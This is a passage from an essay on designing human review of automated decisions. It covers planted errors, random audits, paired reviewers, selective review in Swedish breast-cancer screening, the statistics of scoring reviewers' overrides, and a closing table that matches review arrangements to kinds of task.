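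Planted errors also let an organisation test whether reviewers are judging independently, which is hard to tell from how often they agree with a tool. An external audit of Viogén, a tool that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. The EDPS reads this as a reason to doubt that they were judging independently, but the officers may instead have checked each case and agreed. When an organisation plants an error, it already knows the right answer, so it can see whether reviewers catch the error without waiting for the outcome.

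This still requires a fair number of planted errors. An officer who catches 14 of 20 has a catch rate of 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 46 to 88 per cent. The organisation must also count how often she overrides correct outputs, because people who expect planted errors may simply become more suspicious. The planted errors must resemble real ones, since an officer who spots an applicant aged 212 may still miss a forged payslip.

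The EDPS recommends planted errors and cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training later showed less automation bias. It gives no results from trials of planted errors in the review of automated decisions, so using them in banks or benefit offices still means extrapolating from airports and laboratory studies.

In a random audit, someone other than the original reviewer re-examines a sample of finished files, ideally without seeing what the model or the reviewer decided. The audit uses real files instead of invented ones, but it happens only after the decisions have taken effect and does nothing for people whose files the auditor didn't pick.

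A second reviewer for every file is less useful than it seems, because each reviewer may relax knowing the other is there. If two people each miss 20 per cent of errors independently, both will miss only 4 per cent. But if each relaxes and misses half, 25 per cent get past both, more than the 20 per cent one careful person would miss. The essay on attention cites Cymek (2018), who found that pairs without individual feedback detected fewer failures of an automated system than people working alone. The AI Act requires two people to confirm an identification separately, which guards against one copying the other but doesn't stop either from relaxing. Each reviewer should therefore have an individual record and individual feedback.

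### Reviewing only some cases

A large randomised trial tested selective review in Swedish breast-cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported the trial's safety results for about 80,000 women. An AI system gave a risk score to each of half the mammograms. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest. With the AI system, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under normal screening. The rate of false alarms was 1.5 per cent in both groups.

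The extra cancers detected may be due to chance. The radiologists also saw the AI system's score and marks on the images, so the gain may not have come from how cases were selected. More importantly, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial is good evidence for giving risky cases more attention but not for leaving the others to a machine.

A bank that sends officers only the files its model flags as uncertain relies on the model's estimates of its uncertainty. The EDPS warns that many systems can't estimate this reliably, and errors made with high confidence scores won't be flagged. The bank can look for these errors by reviewing a random sample of unflagged files. If it reviews 500 out of 10,000 and finds 2 errors, its best estimate is about 40 errors in total, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 140. It should also compare these error rates between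 groups of applicants, because a model that is wrong more often about recent immigrants may not give their files lower confidence scores.

### When outcomes can be scored

Feedback on outcomes should help reviewers learn when to trust a model, but Karelaia and Hogarth's review suggests that information about the task helps more than feedback on outcomes alone. A monthly summary of a loan officer's overrides, grouped by type of case, would probably teach her more than a notice each time a borrower defaults.

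Evaluating a reviewer on the outcomes of her overrides takes more data than most organisations expect. Suppose 60 per cent of her overrides are right and the bank wants to show that she does better than a coin toss. It needs about 194 overrides for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. At one override a day, collecting them takes most of a working year, and the bank must then wait for the loans to mature, by which time it may have replaced the model.

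Sometimes waiting longer for outcomes won't help, because no one learns how rejected applicants would have done or, as in college admissions, there is no agreed right answer. Judging reviewers by early signs, such as a payment missed in the first six months, is faster but can reward the wrong decisions if borrowers who miss one payment usually catch up. When outcomes are late, unknown or disputed, it is better to check whether reviewers catch planted errors and to compare their decisions with independent second readings.

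### Combining process and outcome accountability

Where outcomes arrive in time, an organisation can both document the process and score accuracy over many cases. Results from the geopolitical forecasting tournament favoured scoring people's accuracy and also having them explain their reasons, although the forecasters had no model output to review.

For example, a loan officer could record what she checked and any private information she had for a random sample of files. Every quarter, the bank would compare her final decisions with what the model alone would have decided on the same files, as far as it can know the outcomes. If she corrected 30 errors and introduced 24, the net gain of 6 could easily be luck, so the bank should give a single quarter little weight.

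This comparison gives good and bad overrides equal weight. However, the officer can always score zero by approving everything, and a cautious officer may prefer to do that. Planted errors would reveal this strategy. Her manager should see her reasons as well as her override rate, because the experiment with freelancers suggests that people rely on a model less than they should when an evaluator sees only how often they followed it.

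Targets for speed can make these review arrangements ineffective. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated comparisons of income data to send debt notices to welfare recipients. Officials were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS reports that internal targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many notices went out without a proper review.

The table matches arrangements to kinds of work. "Tested" means that an experiment, often in a laboratory, has compared the arrangement's main element with an alternative, and "inferred" means that the recommendation combines results from separate studies.

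| Task structure | Feedback | Private information | Arrangement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elemental, with a strong model | Fast | None | Let the model decide without routine review | Tested |
| Elemental or configural, with errors visible in the file | Slow or none | None | Hold reviewers accountable for accuracy | Tested |
| The same | Slow or none | None | Add planted errors and ask for reasons at random | Inferred |
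| Elemental | Fast or slow | Some | Ask only how much the missing fact should change the output | Tested |
| Configural, with an additive model | Fast | Memory of similar cases | Have reviewers judge first, and score final decisions over many cases | Inferred |
| Configural, with a flexible model | Slow | None | Audit at random, and don't ask for reasons cue by cue | Inferred |
| Changing or unknown | Regular | Some | Score accuracy over many cases and record reasons | Tested without a model, inferred for reviewers |
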